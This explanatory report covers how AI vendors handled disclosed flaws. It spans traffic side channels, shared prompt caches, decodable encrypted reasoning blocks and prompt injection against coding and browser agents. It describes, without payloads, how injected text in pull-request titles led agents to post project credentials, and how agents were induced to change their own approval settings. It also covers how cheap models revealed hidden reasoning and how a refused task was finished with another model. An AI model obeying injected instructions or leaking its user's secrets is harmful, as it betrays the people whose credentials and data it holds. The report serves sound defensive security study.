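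Google's scores are probably lower partly because it streams tokens in groups of about 18 to 56, which the researchers suspect it does for convenience rather than security. Grouping does not fully explain the scores, however, since Amazon scored lowest while sending only one or two tokens at a time, and Alibaba still scored 99% while sending more than four.

The same model could also leak more on one company's servers than on another's. GPT-4.1 mini scored 98.0% when OpenAI hosted it and 89.7% when Microsoft did. The leak depends heavily on how the host delivers replies, so a model's developer cannot fix it for customers who use the model through another company.

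### How the vendors responded

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying vendors in June 2025, with help from the Microsoft team that handles security reports. They write that they notified 28 providers, but they tested 28 models from only 11 providers, so the number is probably a mistake. They may also have contacted companies whose services they did not test, since they thank Meta, which is not among the 11, for its cooperation.

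OpenAI and xAI fixed the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, for reasons that McDonald and Bar Or do not explain, and several others never answered repeated messages. The two researchers published in November, about five months after the first reports.

OpenAI's fix is nearly the same as one Cloudflare had described publicly a year earlier. It adds a field called "obfuscation" to each streamed message and fills it with random text of varying length. Microsoft's blog post on the attack, *Whisper Leak* (2025), says that its cloud service Azure later copied OpenAI's field and that Mistral added a similar one called "p". Rivals can evidently agree on a fix without much negotiation when it is easy to implement, does not change the product and is already public.

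OpenAI's change added a field named "obfuscation", which its customers could see while Mistral and Microsoft were still working on their own changes. The field was a fairly clear hint to attackers, but it probably did little harm because the token-length attack had already been public for more than a year.

OpenAI and xAI had fixes two months before Azure, so the dates do not suggest that Microsoft fixed its own product before warning its rivals. But the researchers published only after Azure had its fix, and an outsider cannot tell whether they would have waited as long for a competitor.

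They also did not name the providers that declined or failed to answer. This spares those companies embarrassment but does little to hide them from attackers, who can compare the list of tested providers with the four that announced fixes. It also makes it harder for users to follow Microsoft's advice to prefer providers with protections, because they cannot tell whether one of the other seven refused to act, ignored the report or thought its existing design was good enough.

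OpenAI was one of the vendors that patched the token-length flaw in early 2024, according to Weiss and colleagues. But in 2025 its programming interface was still sending tokens one at a time, and packet sizes alone were enough for scores of 97% to 99%. Neither team explains why the earlier patch didn't prevent this. It may have covered only the ChatGPT website, or OpenAI may have later removed it.

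### How much risk remains after the fixes

McDonald and Bar Or tested padding and two other mitigations, batching (sending several tokens together) and packet injection (sending fake packets at random moments between the real ones). They measured padding on live traffic from Azure and simulated the other two on traffic they had already recorded.

| Mitigation, tested on GPT-4o mini | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
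|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Batching in groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth streaming |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The researchers chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because it was unusually hard to protect. For xAI's Grok 3 mini, by contrast, packet injection reduced the attack's score based on packet sizes from 90% to 72%.

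Microsoft concluded that padding on Azure had reduced the attack to a level it considers "no longer a practical risk". A score of 92.9% sounds like weak support for that. But the score is a poor guide to practical risk, because in ordinary traffic very few conversations concern any one sensitive topic. Suppose there are 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. If a classifier flags a share r of the target conversations and a share f of the others, then

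precision = r / (r + 10,000f)

Conversations on other topics far outnumber the target conversations, so even a tiny false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or calculated each model's precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real targets, before the fixes. For 17 models they projected 100% precision at 20% recall, which would let an eavesdropper catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

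That result depends on very few test cases. The published numbers are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the 11,716, and 100% precision means that the classifier raised no false alarms among them. A single false alarm would make the false-alarm rate, f, 1/2,340, or about 4.3 false alarms for every real target conversation. At 10% recall, precision would then be 0.1 / (0.1 + 4.3), or 2.3%, the figure the researchers give for four of the models. One misclassified Quora question can therefore lower the projected precision from 100% to 2.3%. McDonald and Bar Or caution that these projections go well beyond their data.

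Nobody can check Microsoft's reassurance against the most important measure, projected precision, because the researchers did not publish it for padded traffic. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4% without padding, about the same as its padded score in the later test, and its projected precision was 100% at 5% recall. The two tests used different data, so the comparison is rough, but a score near 93% does not rule out a useful attack.

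The effort required is a better argument for Microsoft's view. McDonald said in *Whisper Leak*, a December 2025 episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, that collecting the data for one model took about a week on a rented machine. An attacker also needs a separate classifier for each model and a way to observe the victim's network traffic. These requirements would deter most criminals, but not a government that controls an internet provider. Such a government could also have recorded traffic before the fixes, and padding added in August 2025 doesn't protect a conversation recorded in July. The attack became more accurate with more training data, so a well-funded eavesdropper would probably do better than the two researchers did.

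McDonald and Bar Or are more cautious than the blog post from their employer, Microsoft. Their paper says the remaining risk is likely not practical with current techniques, but that better methods could change this. In the interview, McDonald called padding an imperfect solution and recommended combining it with batching. Bar Or preferred not streaming replies where users do not need it. Microsoft's judgement seems reasonable for most people, but the published evidence is too limited for a dissident to rely on.

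Padding also doesn't change the timing of packets. Classifiers that used only the gaps between packets scored about 70% on average in the Whisper Leak tests, and up to 85% for one model on Azure. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (February 2026) collected two more papers on such leaks. Both concern methods that speed up a model by letting it produce easy text faster than hard text. In one, Carlini and Nasr used the resulting changes in speed to tell specific messages apart, or to infer the user's language, on ChatGPT and Claude.

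Later measurements confirm that the underlying leak is widespread. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten models for *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026). Their classifier used the sizes and timings of the encrypted data to identify which of six kinds of request the user had made. It was right 76.7% of the time, against about 17% for guessing, and it identified the model 97.7% of the time. Because the researchers ran downloadable models on their own server, the results do not show how well OpenAI's or Azure's padding works, but they do suggest that a company hosting an open model itself needs to add its own protection.

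### Shared prompt caches

The third team found a timing leak that an attacker could use without watching anyone's network. A model does a lot of calculation on a prompt before it produces the first token. Many providers cache the results for a while and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text, so the reply starts sooner. If all customers share one cache, a customer who gets a fast reply can infer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

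Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching shared between accounts in September and October 2024. From one account they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. From another account, in a different organisation where possible, they sent a prompt with the same first 95% but a different ending, and timed how long the first token of the reply took to arrive. They compared these times with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each kind. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

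The team detected caching from response times at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of them (OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure, Perplexity, Replicate, Fireworks, Deep Infra and Lepton) shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within each customer's organisation, as its documentation stated, and the team did not count this as a flaw. DeepSeek also cached prompts, with a separate cache for each user, but the team could not detect the caching from its response times.

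Gu and colleagues told all eight providers in October 2024 and gave them 60 days. They published in February 2025, later than they had promised. To their knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as separating customers' caches or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the shared cache in its affected model before publication. The team does not name the others, so customers of the other providers would have had to ask whether anything had changed or repeat the test, which cost less than $9.

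The practical danger was smaller than in the streaming cases, because an attacker had to guess the beginning of another customer's prompt exactly, and the team found no practical way to extract an unknown prompt token by token. But the leak revealed a commercial secret. Only one type of transformer can reuse work for prompts that begin the same way but end differently, so the test showed which type OpenAI used for a model whose design it had never published.

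Percy Liang, a member of the team, had co-founded Together AI, one of the 17 providers. The researchers disclosed this in the paper and wrote that they had tested Together the same way as the others and had not shared the results with it before publication. This was a careful way to handle a conflict of interest, though they still published flaws in seven of Together's competitors and none in Together's service, where they detected no caching.

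Shared caches can be fixed much more completely than streaming can. A provider can give each customer a separate cache and lose little speed, because different customers rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many AI providers, could undo this separation. If OpenRouter sends different customers' requests under one shared account, a provider may treat them as a single organisation and let them share a cache.

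Providers that want to keep a shared cache can instead delay fast replies so that they look slow. *Mirage* (2026) proposes a way to do this for streamed replies. Delaying only the first token is unsafe, because the model keeps generating tokens during the delay and they then arrive in a burst. Mirage delays every token by the same amount, which preserves the gaps between them. To hide the difference reliably, it has to imitate an unusually slow reply instead of an average one, so customers lose much of the speed gained from caching.

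## Encrypted reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the same weakness in how they hid their models' reasoning from customers. A cryptographer reported it to two of the companies in May, and neither accepted it as a security flaw. That summer, researchers used it to recover passwords from public files. By August, their attack no longer worked at any of the three companies.

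### Why the companies send hidden reasoning to customers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. Competitors want this text for distillation, which means training one model on another's output, because reasoning is better training material than finished answers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a small model scored 68.4% on a maths test after training on an OpenAI model's answers, and 76.0% after training on rough reconstructions of its reasoning. The chain of thought can also contain private data, or harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer.

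AI companies therefore stopped showing their models' full reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned all of its reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and encrypt the rest.

The model still needs its earlier reasoning to continue some tasks, for instance when it calls an outside tool to check a flight's status and waits for the result. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* tells developers to supply the earlier reasoning in such cases, and Google's *Thought signatures* warns that Gemini 3 models will return an error without it. A company could keep the reasoning on its own servers, but that takes storage, and some customers pay for a service that stores nothing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company will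 not retain prompts or responses after processing a request.

As a compromise, all three companies encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer as a block of unreadable text, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. If anyone alters the block, the company's server rejects it.

This check protects a block's contents but doesn't restrict where the block is used. None of the companies tied its blocks firmly to one user, conversation and model. Panfilov and colleagues infer that each company encrypted every customer's reasoning with a single key, so its servers would accept a block from another customer's session. In July 2026, every Gemini model they tested accepted blocks from all the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from one another and from older models, and the Claude models did the same, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's blocks.

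Portable blocks let customers switch to a cheaper model in the middle of a task, trim a long conversation or resume an old one. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), an incident report from January, describes several hours in which blocks from one cloud platform failed on another. Anthropic treated this as a fault and fixed it the same day.

### Green's report in May

The cryptographer Matthew Green came across the blocks while setting up an AI agent, when he got an error message about a signature on the model's thinking. He spent a weekend investigating and published the results on 29 May as *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026).

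Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted blocks from other sessions and other accounts. In one test, an OpenAI model reasoned about a social security number in one account, and the number then appeared in a reply to a different account that had never mentioned it. He could not turn this into a useful attack, because when he told the first model to keep something out of its answer, the second mostly kept it out too. He also found that the length of the hidden reasoning could reveal a secret in an application's instructions, a side channel similar to those in streamed replies.

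The companies' safeguards slowed him down. OpenAI's coding agent stopped work until he uploaded pictures of his driving licence. Later, that agent and Anthropic's refused to help him extract confidential information, so he finished the work with Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model.

Green reported both findings to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programs. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in either finding, though it said it might warn application developers in its documentation. Green took their answers as permission to publish.

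Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that "the providers" had not acknowledged any security implications. Green attributes that judgement only to Anthropic. OpenAI closed the report before assessing its severity, much as several recipients of the Trojan Source report had done in 2021. Green does not mention telling Google.

Green himself called Anthropic's decision reasonable, except for its trust in application developers. His evidence supports that view, because he admitted he had mainly shown that information a model would reveal anyway could also end up in an encrypted block, and a bounty programme cannot pay for every oddity that might later matter.

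A company can decline to pay for a report and still change the product, though. Green also argued that blocks should not work across sessions or accounts, and that companies are better off "patching holes before you see the water coming through them". Anthropic was better placed than Green to look for the harm, since it could decrypt the blocks and knew how well each of its models resisted attack. Panfilov and colleagues also thought that tying blocks to an account would have taken few resources. However, Anthropic had isolated Fable 5's blocks by July, so it may already have been changing the design for its own reasons.

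A vendor that rejects a report has little reason to ask the finder to keep the flaw secret. If rivals share the flaw, they also lose the protection of an embargo. Google's customers faced a published weakness because of decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google may never have received a report.

### What the second team recovered

Green wrote that he was publishing partly so that someone else could try. Panfilov and seven colleagues, most of them at research institutes in Tübingen, then found the step he had been missing, which was to induce a company's cheaper model to write out a block that a better one had produced. Each company's best models had strong safeguards against revealing their reasoning, but its cheaper models did not.

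The team had no originals to compare with the recovered text, so it compared lengths. For 120 programming problems per model, it divided the number of recovered tokens by the number of reasoning tokens the company had billed. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, and between 82% and 89% of the texts were within 5% of the billed length, according to a blog post of the same title by Luca Beurer-Kellner, a member of the team at the security company Snyk. A model that was summarising or inventing text would be unlikely to match the lengths so consistently, though the match does not prove that every word is right.

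The researchers then looked for blocks that other people had published. Developers often post complete records of an AI agent's work so that others can check or repeat it. The team collected 6,708 of these records, or sessions, from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and decoded 315,320 blocks. A language model flagged private information in 1,028 of the blocks (0.3%) and 328 of the sessions (4.9%).

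| Recovered from genuine users' sessions | Number |
|---|---|
| API keys, which let software use a paid service | 62 |
| Passwords | 33 |
| Access tokens | 24 |
| Private keys | 7 |
| Personal email addresses | 30 |
| Names | 130 |
| Postal addresses | 36 |

The paper's summary gives higher totals of 367 personal details and 182 credentials, but these include test sessions, some of which used invented people.

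Some of the secrets leaked because users had tried to remove them. When a developer asked an agent to remove passwords before publishing a project, the model would list the passwords in its hidden reasoning as things to delete. The developer then published a transcript with no visible passwords, but the list was still inside an encrypted block.

Most of the private information the team recovered was already exposed. The team found 704 private items in genuine users' reasoning, and all but 64 also appeared in the visible part of the same session, where anyone could read them without exploiting the flaw. The items included 95 API keys and passwords, so at least 31 of those were also visible. The flaw made careless publication worse, but it was not the main cause of the leaks in this sample. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones, which seems likely,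 but they had no private logs to test.

The flaw also let an attacker plant an instruction in a reasoning block within a shared session, and a model that resumed the session would treat the instruction as its own earlier thinking. A competitor could also collect reasoning for distillation at an estimated $720 per 10,000 blocks, without sending any requests to the model that produced them.

The team reported all this to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Hugging Face and Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The AI companies all acknowledged the report, and the attack then stopped working. The researchers give no dates, but a report that included their results on GPT-5.6 can have reached OpenAI at most 33 days before the paper was published. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, according to its *Changelog*, and the paper was public by 11 August.

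The researchers deleted the secrets as soon as they had counted them, and they do not mention contacting the owners. They gave their preliminary findings to the AI companies and the sites that hosted the logs so that those companies could reduce the risk to affected users. Deleting the secrets limited the team's handling of stolen data, but the owners had to rely on someone else to warn them. The researchers did publish long passages of decoded reasoning, which the companies had kept secret. In contrast, the team that measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden width in 2023 withheld a single number at OpenAI's request.

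### Why the second report succeeded

Publicity is a poor explanation for the companies' actions. They had already acted by the time the paper drew wide attention, with 机器之心, in *116页论文教你「蒸馏」Claude、GPT-5.6* (2026), counting 2.2 million views on social media within 19 hours. Green's post had been public for almost six weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, yet the new models still accepted blocks from other sessions. The prospect of publicity may have mattered more, since the companies could see that a paper with working attacks was coming.

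Telling all three companies probably helped in Google's case, if only because Green seems not to have told Google. It may also have added some pressure, since no company would want to be the only one still vulnerable on the day of publication. That pressure was not enough in the streamed-reply cases, where several vendors never answered.

The strongest explanation is that the second team demonstrated harm, particularly to the companies themselves. A company could have blamed passwords in public logs on the people who posted them, but it could hardly dismiss the exposure of its own models' reasoning, which it had tried to hide from competitors. Anthropic's later account of its changes is consistent with this, since it is mostly about distillation and mentions leaked transcripts only briefly. Still, the two reports differed in so many ways that nobody outside the companies can be sure which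 difference mattered.

If vendors act only on demonstrated harm, finders must do a lot to get a flaw fixed. Panfilov and colleagues spent about $30,000 on access to the models and decoded hundreds of thousands of strangers' blocks. Few finders have that much money, and some would reasonably hesitate to read other people's data to demonstrate harm. The standard also encourages finders to build working attacks while customers remain exposed. Beurer-Kellner writes that many people came forward with similar techniques after the paper appeared, so others may well have been reading hidden reasoning before the companies acted.

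### Proposed fixes and their costs

Panfilov and colleagues proposed several changes to the design, each with a cost for the companies or their customers.

| Fix | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning on the company's servers and give the customer only a reference number | Any use of blocks outside the company's control | Storage, complexity and conflict with promises to retain nothing |
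| Tie each block to an account | Decoding blocks from someone else's logs | Customers cannot freely move sessions between accounts |
| Tie each block to a conversation | Reusing a single block elsewhere | Software can no longer edit earlier messages freely |
| Restrict which models can read a block | Using a weak model to read a strong model's reasoning | The reasoning is lost when a customer switches to a cheaper model |

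Server-side storage removes the most risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic already store some customer data. OpenAI lets developers refer to a stored response by its number instead of returning the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, customers must accept 30 days of data retention to use its newest Fable models. In November, the company also began offering conversations that it keeps on its servers for up to an hour after their last use. The main obstacle is that some customers want nothing stored.

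The account check is the simplest fix. The company puts the user's identity in the protected part of the block and compares it with the identity of whoever sends the block back.

Tying a block to its conversation is harder, because honest customers also change their conversations. They shorten old messages to save money, or try two continuations from the same point. The team's proposal gives each block a tag that depends on the one before it. In slightly simplified notation,

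tag(n + 1) = H(user, session, H(block n, salt₂), salt₁)

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, and the salts are extra values mixed into the calculation. Suppose someone copies only the third block of a conversation into another one. Its tag depends on the second block, which is missing, so the server rejects it. The customer can still branch from an earlier point, because both branches inherit the same tags up to there.

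Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that the tags do not stop an attacker who copies the whole conversation in order. Anyone who downloads a complete public log has the whole conversation, so the tags work best alongside the account check.

Anthropic has since introduced versions of all three restrictions. From 1 September, only Fable 5.1 and newer models could read Fable 5.1's blocks, and for new accounts the server checked that nothing earlier in the conversation had changed. On 28 September, Anthropic tied the blocks of a new model, Sonnet 5.5, to the account that had produced them. On 9 November, it launched Fable 5.2 with the conversation check for every account. The rule about models is sensible because it lets customers keep earlier reasoning when they move to a stronger model but prevents attackers from giving a strong model's reasoning to a weak one.

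The conversation check has been a burden for developers. Software that edits earlier messages can now receive an error. Anthropic's help article on the change, *Preserved thinking*, warns that discarding the affected blocks instead can significantly increase the amount of text a customer pays for. Anthropic built new features for shortening conversations and changing an agent's tools partway through. It also exempted older accounts from the check on Fable 5.1 and three other models, explaining that it started with new accounts because most distillation-related abuse came from them.

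No encryption scheme can fully hide the reasoning, because the model itself has to read it and somebody may find a way to make the model repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues recommend training models to refuse such requests. They also question whether companies should hide reasoning at all. A company could delete the reasoning after each reply, although this would reduce continuity in long tasks. Alternatively, it could stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, whose secrets are worth less, so that users could at least see what they were publishing.

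### Whether old logs are still readable

The published accounts disagree on this. Beurer-Kellner says the fix was largely stricter checks, such as allowing a block to work only in its own conversation and with the model that produced it. If every company had applied such checks to old blocks, the public logs would now be useless to an attacker.

Anthropic's documentation describes a weaker restriction. According to its developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, every Claude model can still read blocks from Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those families. The account restriction covers only Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and the release notes confirm that it does not affect blocks from earlier models. Claude models can therefore probably still process old blocks from a stranger's log. The team's method for making a model reveal the contents of those blocks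 has stopped working, but a new method might succeed.

Panfilov and colleagues argue that logs that are already public can be protected only if the companies retire the old encryption keys and refuse every block that depends on them. This would also prevent customers from resuming old sessions, so the team suggested a transition period in which customers could have their own archives re-encrypted. Neither Anthropic's release notes nor OpenAI's changelog recorded such a step between July and early November. The late-August version of Google's guide to its blocks did not describe them as tied to an account or a conversation. It is safest to assume that old logs are protected for now but not permanently.

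Beurer-Kellner advises people who have shared such logs to treat any secret in them as breached, which means replacing passwords and keys. Removing the blocks from a public page protects only against people who have not already copied it. For future logs, Anthropic's developer guide says that anyone who removes a secret should also remove every reasoning block after the secret first appeared.

None of the three companies appears to have published a security advisory. Neither Anthropic's release notes for August nor OpenAI's changelog mentions the flaw. In a help article, which is the closest thing to an advisory, Anthropic acknowledges that a user could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation, and adds that the account check helps to protect shared or leaked transcripts. But the article presents the change as a defence against distillation, and it does not tell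 people who have already published logs to replace their passwords.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the case in its AI incident monitor as *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data*. Software wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official view. A developer whose password is in one of the public logs would probably have learned of the danger from the researchers or the press, if at all.

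## Prompt injection in rival coding and browser agents, 2025 and 2026

By April 2026, Anthropic, Google and GitHub had each paid a researcher who showed that outsiders could steal a project's credentials through their AI coding agents, but none had published an advisory to warn users. A December 2025 report on AI code editors covered at least ten rival products, and a September 2026 report on browser assistants covered five.

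### Why the same attack works on rival agents

An agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by editing code, running commands or filling in web forms. It usually has to read text from strangers, hold passwords or use its user's logged-in accounts, and act without asking about every step. An attacker can exploit this combination through prompt injection by hiding an instruction in a web page, an email or a bug report. The agent may then follow the instruction with its user's permissions.

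The security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of such attacks in August 2025 and called the pattern the AI Kill Chain. Willison explains in *The Summer of Johann* that the injected text first turns the agent into a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. The agent then uses one of its tools automatically. Many products try to prevent this last step by asking the user to approve each action, but some attacks make the agent change its own settings so that the tool no longer needs approval.

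Rival agents share this weakness because they compete to do the same jobs. A code reviewer has to read strangers' code to be of any use, and a browser assistant is more useful if it can open the user's email. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs showed that an email, a calendar invitation or a link could make five browser agents act against their users. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists them as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. The companies also share flaws in the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools, but those come from their use of the same protocol.

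### Comment and Control

GitHub lets a software project run automatic jobs when someone reports a problem or proposes a change to the code. Many projects use these jobs to run AI agents, which often have access to the project's credentials for other services. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found that Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review would follow instructions in the title of a proposed change, and that an attacker could make it post those credentials in a public comment. The attacker needed no server of their own, because the instructions and the stolen data both travelled through GitHub. Guan called the attack Comment and Control, a pun on the "command and control" channels that attackers use to direct hacked computers.

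In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) describes working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the same approach on other agents. It worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Copilot was harder to attack because a victim had to assign it the task and GitHub had added three defences. Guan got past all three, which filtered credentials, scanned outgoing code for secrets and restricted network connections.

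The reports reached the companies over several months, starting with Anthropic, and Guan published on 15 April 2026.

| Vendor | First answer | Severity | Bounty | Change | CVE or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepted the report | 9.4 out of 10 (critical) | $100 | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation | None |
| Google | Accepted the report | No score given | $1,337 | No details given | None |
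| GitHub | Closed it as a known issue that it could not reproduce | No significant risk | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | None |

GitHub first dismissed the report, then reopened it after Guan showed that Copilot's code contained a filter meant to prevent this kind of theft. It called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and paid $500 as thanks. A less persistent finder would probably have given up after the dismissal.

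Not every project that used one of these agents was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from a separate copy of the code. The attack requires this protection to be off, and some projects turn it off so that their agents can work on outsiders' contributions.

A similar set of flaws appeared four months later. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that a single malicious GitHub issue could compromise coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations, and Anthropic also issued several patches and a CVE. Anthropic may have changed its practice after the criticism in April, or considered the new flaws more serious because they let an attacker run code.

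### IDEsaster

A programmer's code editor, or integrated development environment (IDE), can open files, run programs and load settings from a project's folder. These features were reasonably safe while a person decided when to use them. An AI agent inside the editor can also use them, so an attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection can use them as well.

Ari Marzouk, a security researcher, spent six months testing AI editors and coding assistants for this problem and named the results IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 flaws that exposed data or let an attacker run code. Marzouk was most surprised that the same attack chains affected every AI editor tested. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* lists GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie, Cline, Gemini CLI and Claude Code among the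 affected products.

In an interview with the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Marzouk traced the flaws to the base editor that many of these products share. IDEsaster is therefore partly a vertical case, in which a change to the base editor could protect several products at once. But an agent's maker can also stop its agent from changing dangerous settings, whatever the editor allows. The editor's developers and the agents' makers could thus each leave the work to the other, as with Trojan Source.

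The vendors mostly handled IDEsaster product by product. Of the 30 or more flaws, 24 received CVEs, so the case has no single severity rating or fix date. Marzouk worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so the published list included a product of the finder's employer as well as competitors' products, unlike the Google researchers' results on hidden widths.

### Browser extensions that control AI assistants

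In September 2026 the security company Forever Security published BragJack, a way for one browser extension to take over five competing AI assistants. Each assistant has a part inside the browser that can see pages and take actions, and a model on its vendor's servers that directs it. The browser part accepts commands only from one trusted web page. An extension with two common permissions, similar to those of an ad blocker, could put its own code into that page and issue commands as if it were the vendor.

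| Product | Report | What the extension could do | Severity | Bounty | Fix | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | 23 October 2025 | Read files, use the camera and microphone, take screenshots | 8.8 | $7,000 | Early January 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft Edge | 2026 | Control the agent | 4.2 | $5,000 | 2 July 2026 | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | 2026 | Control the agent, read files, see browsing history | No score | $7,000 | No public date | None |
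| Opera Neon | 2026 | Control the agent | No score | $900 | No public date | None |
| Claude in Chrome | 2026 | Control the agent | No score | $600 | No public date | None |

All five vendors paid bounties, which shows they took the reports seriously, but there is public evidence of a fix only for Google and Microsoft. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) notes that the findings for the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account.

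The Chrome finding came first. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported it to Google, which reproduced the attack and fixed it in about eleven weeks. The researcher Gal Weizman, now at Forever Security, described it publicly in March 2026. Google had already fixed Chrome by then, but Microsoft did not fix Edge until July. For almost four months, anyone who read about the Chrome attack could have tried the same idea on Edge. FIRST had warned about this danger, and Unit 42's write-up named Edge and Comet as browsers with similar assistants.

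If Weizman thought of testing the other products only after publishing the Chrome flaw, nobody could have coordinated the five disclosures. Still, when several companies launch the same kind of feature, someone who finds a flaw in one product has good reason to test the others before publishing. Both security companies also had a commercial interest. Palo Alto Networks offers a browser designed to block such extensions, and Forever Security promotes control over extensions and AI agents.

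In BragJack, the extension takes over the channel through which the agent receives legitimate commands. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, uses Forever Security's name for this, "prompt forcing". Prompt injection in the strict sense instead hides instructions in material the agent reads. The distinction matters for disclosure because a browser can stop an extension from altering a trusted page, but no vendor can stop an agent from reading untrusted text without making the agent much less useful. This is probably one reason Google and Microsoft handled BragJack as an ordinary software flaw, with CVEs and numbered releases.

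But even an ordinary software flaw can go unfixed. In July, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* that another way for extensions to manipulate Claude for Chrome still worked after researchers had alerted Anthropic several times.

### Different severity ratings for the same flaw

Anthropic rated Comment and Control critical, while GitHub at first saw no significant risk in it. Copilot's additional defences and the need for a victim's help could justify some of this difference but not all of it, because Guan had defeated the defences and the victim would see only a harmless request.

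Chrome's 8.8 and Edge's 4.2 are scores on CVSS, a ten-point scale that FIRST maintains. Version 3.1 of CVSS combines the harm a flaw can do with the ease of the attack. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the formula is

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × E

rounded up to one decimal place. C, I and A measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a partial loss and 0.56 for a serious one. E measures how easy the attack is. For an attack over a network that requires no account but needs some action by the user, E is about 0.345 if the attack is simple and 0.197 if it is difficult.

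| Assessor's view of the harm | Simple attack | Difficult attack |
|---|---|---|
| Serious loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Partial loss of confidentiality and integrity only | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Two of these results match the published scores for Chrome and Edge, though the assessors may have reached them differently. In this illustration, most of the gap comes from the judgement about harm. That judgement is partly reasonable, because the Chrome attack reached the user's files and camera, while the Edge attack reached only the agent. But an agent may be logged in to all the same accounts as its user. In one of Weizman's demonstrations, an agent summarised a user's emails and sent the summary to the attacker, which is hard to call a partial loss of confidentiality. CVSS was designed for software with fairly fixed abilities, and it offers little guidance on scoring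 an agent whose abilities depend on the accounts it can use.

The bounties are also a poor guide to severity. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it had rated 9.4, and Microsoft paid $5,000 for one with a score of 4.2. Guan's bounties totaled $1,937. A finder who wants to be paid has more reason to look for conventional browser flaws than for prompt injection, even where prompt injection could do more damage.

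### Fixes without public notice

Many of these flaws have no CVE, and the type of flaw does not fully explain which ones do.

| Disclosure | Scope | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| IDEsaster, December 2025 | More than 30 flaws | 24 |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | 3 products | 0 |
| BragJack, September 2026 | 5 products | 2 |

The BragJack extension could read local files through either Chrome or Comet, both browsers that people install on their own computers. Each vendor paid $7,000, but only Chrome's flaw received a CVE.

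A quiet fix most immediately hurts people who use an old version. Projects on GitHub often "pin" an agent to an exact version so that an update can't break their work or introduce malicious code, and they keep running that version until someone changes it. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that "some of the users are pinned to a vulnerable version". Companies commonly use software that compares their installed versions with lists of CVEs, but it can't flag a flaw that has no CVE. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* also describes users of older versions as unaware of the risk.

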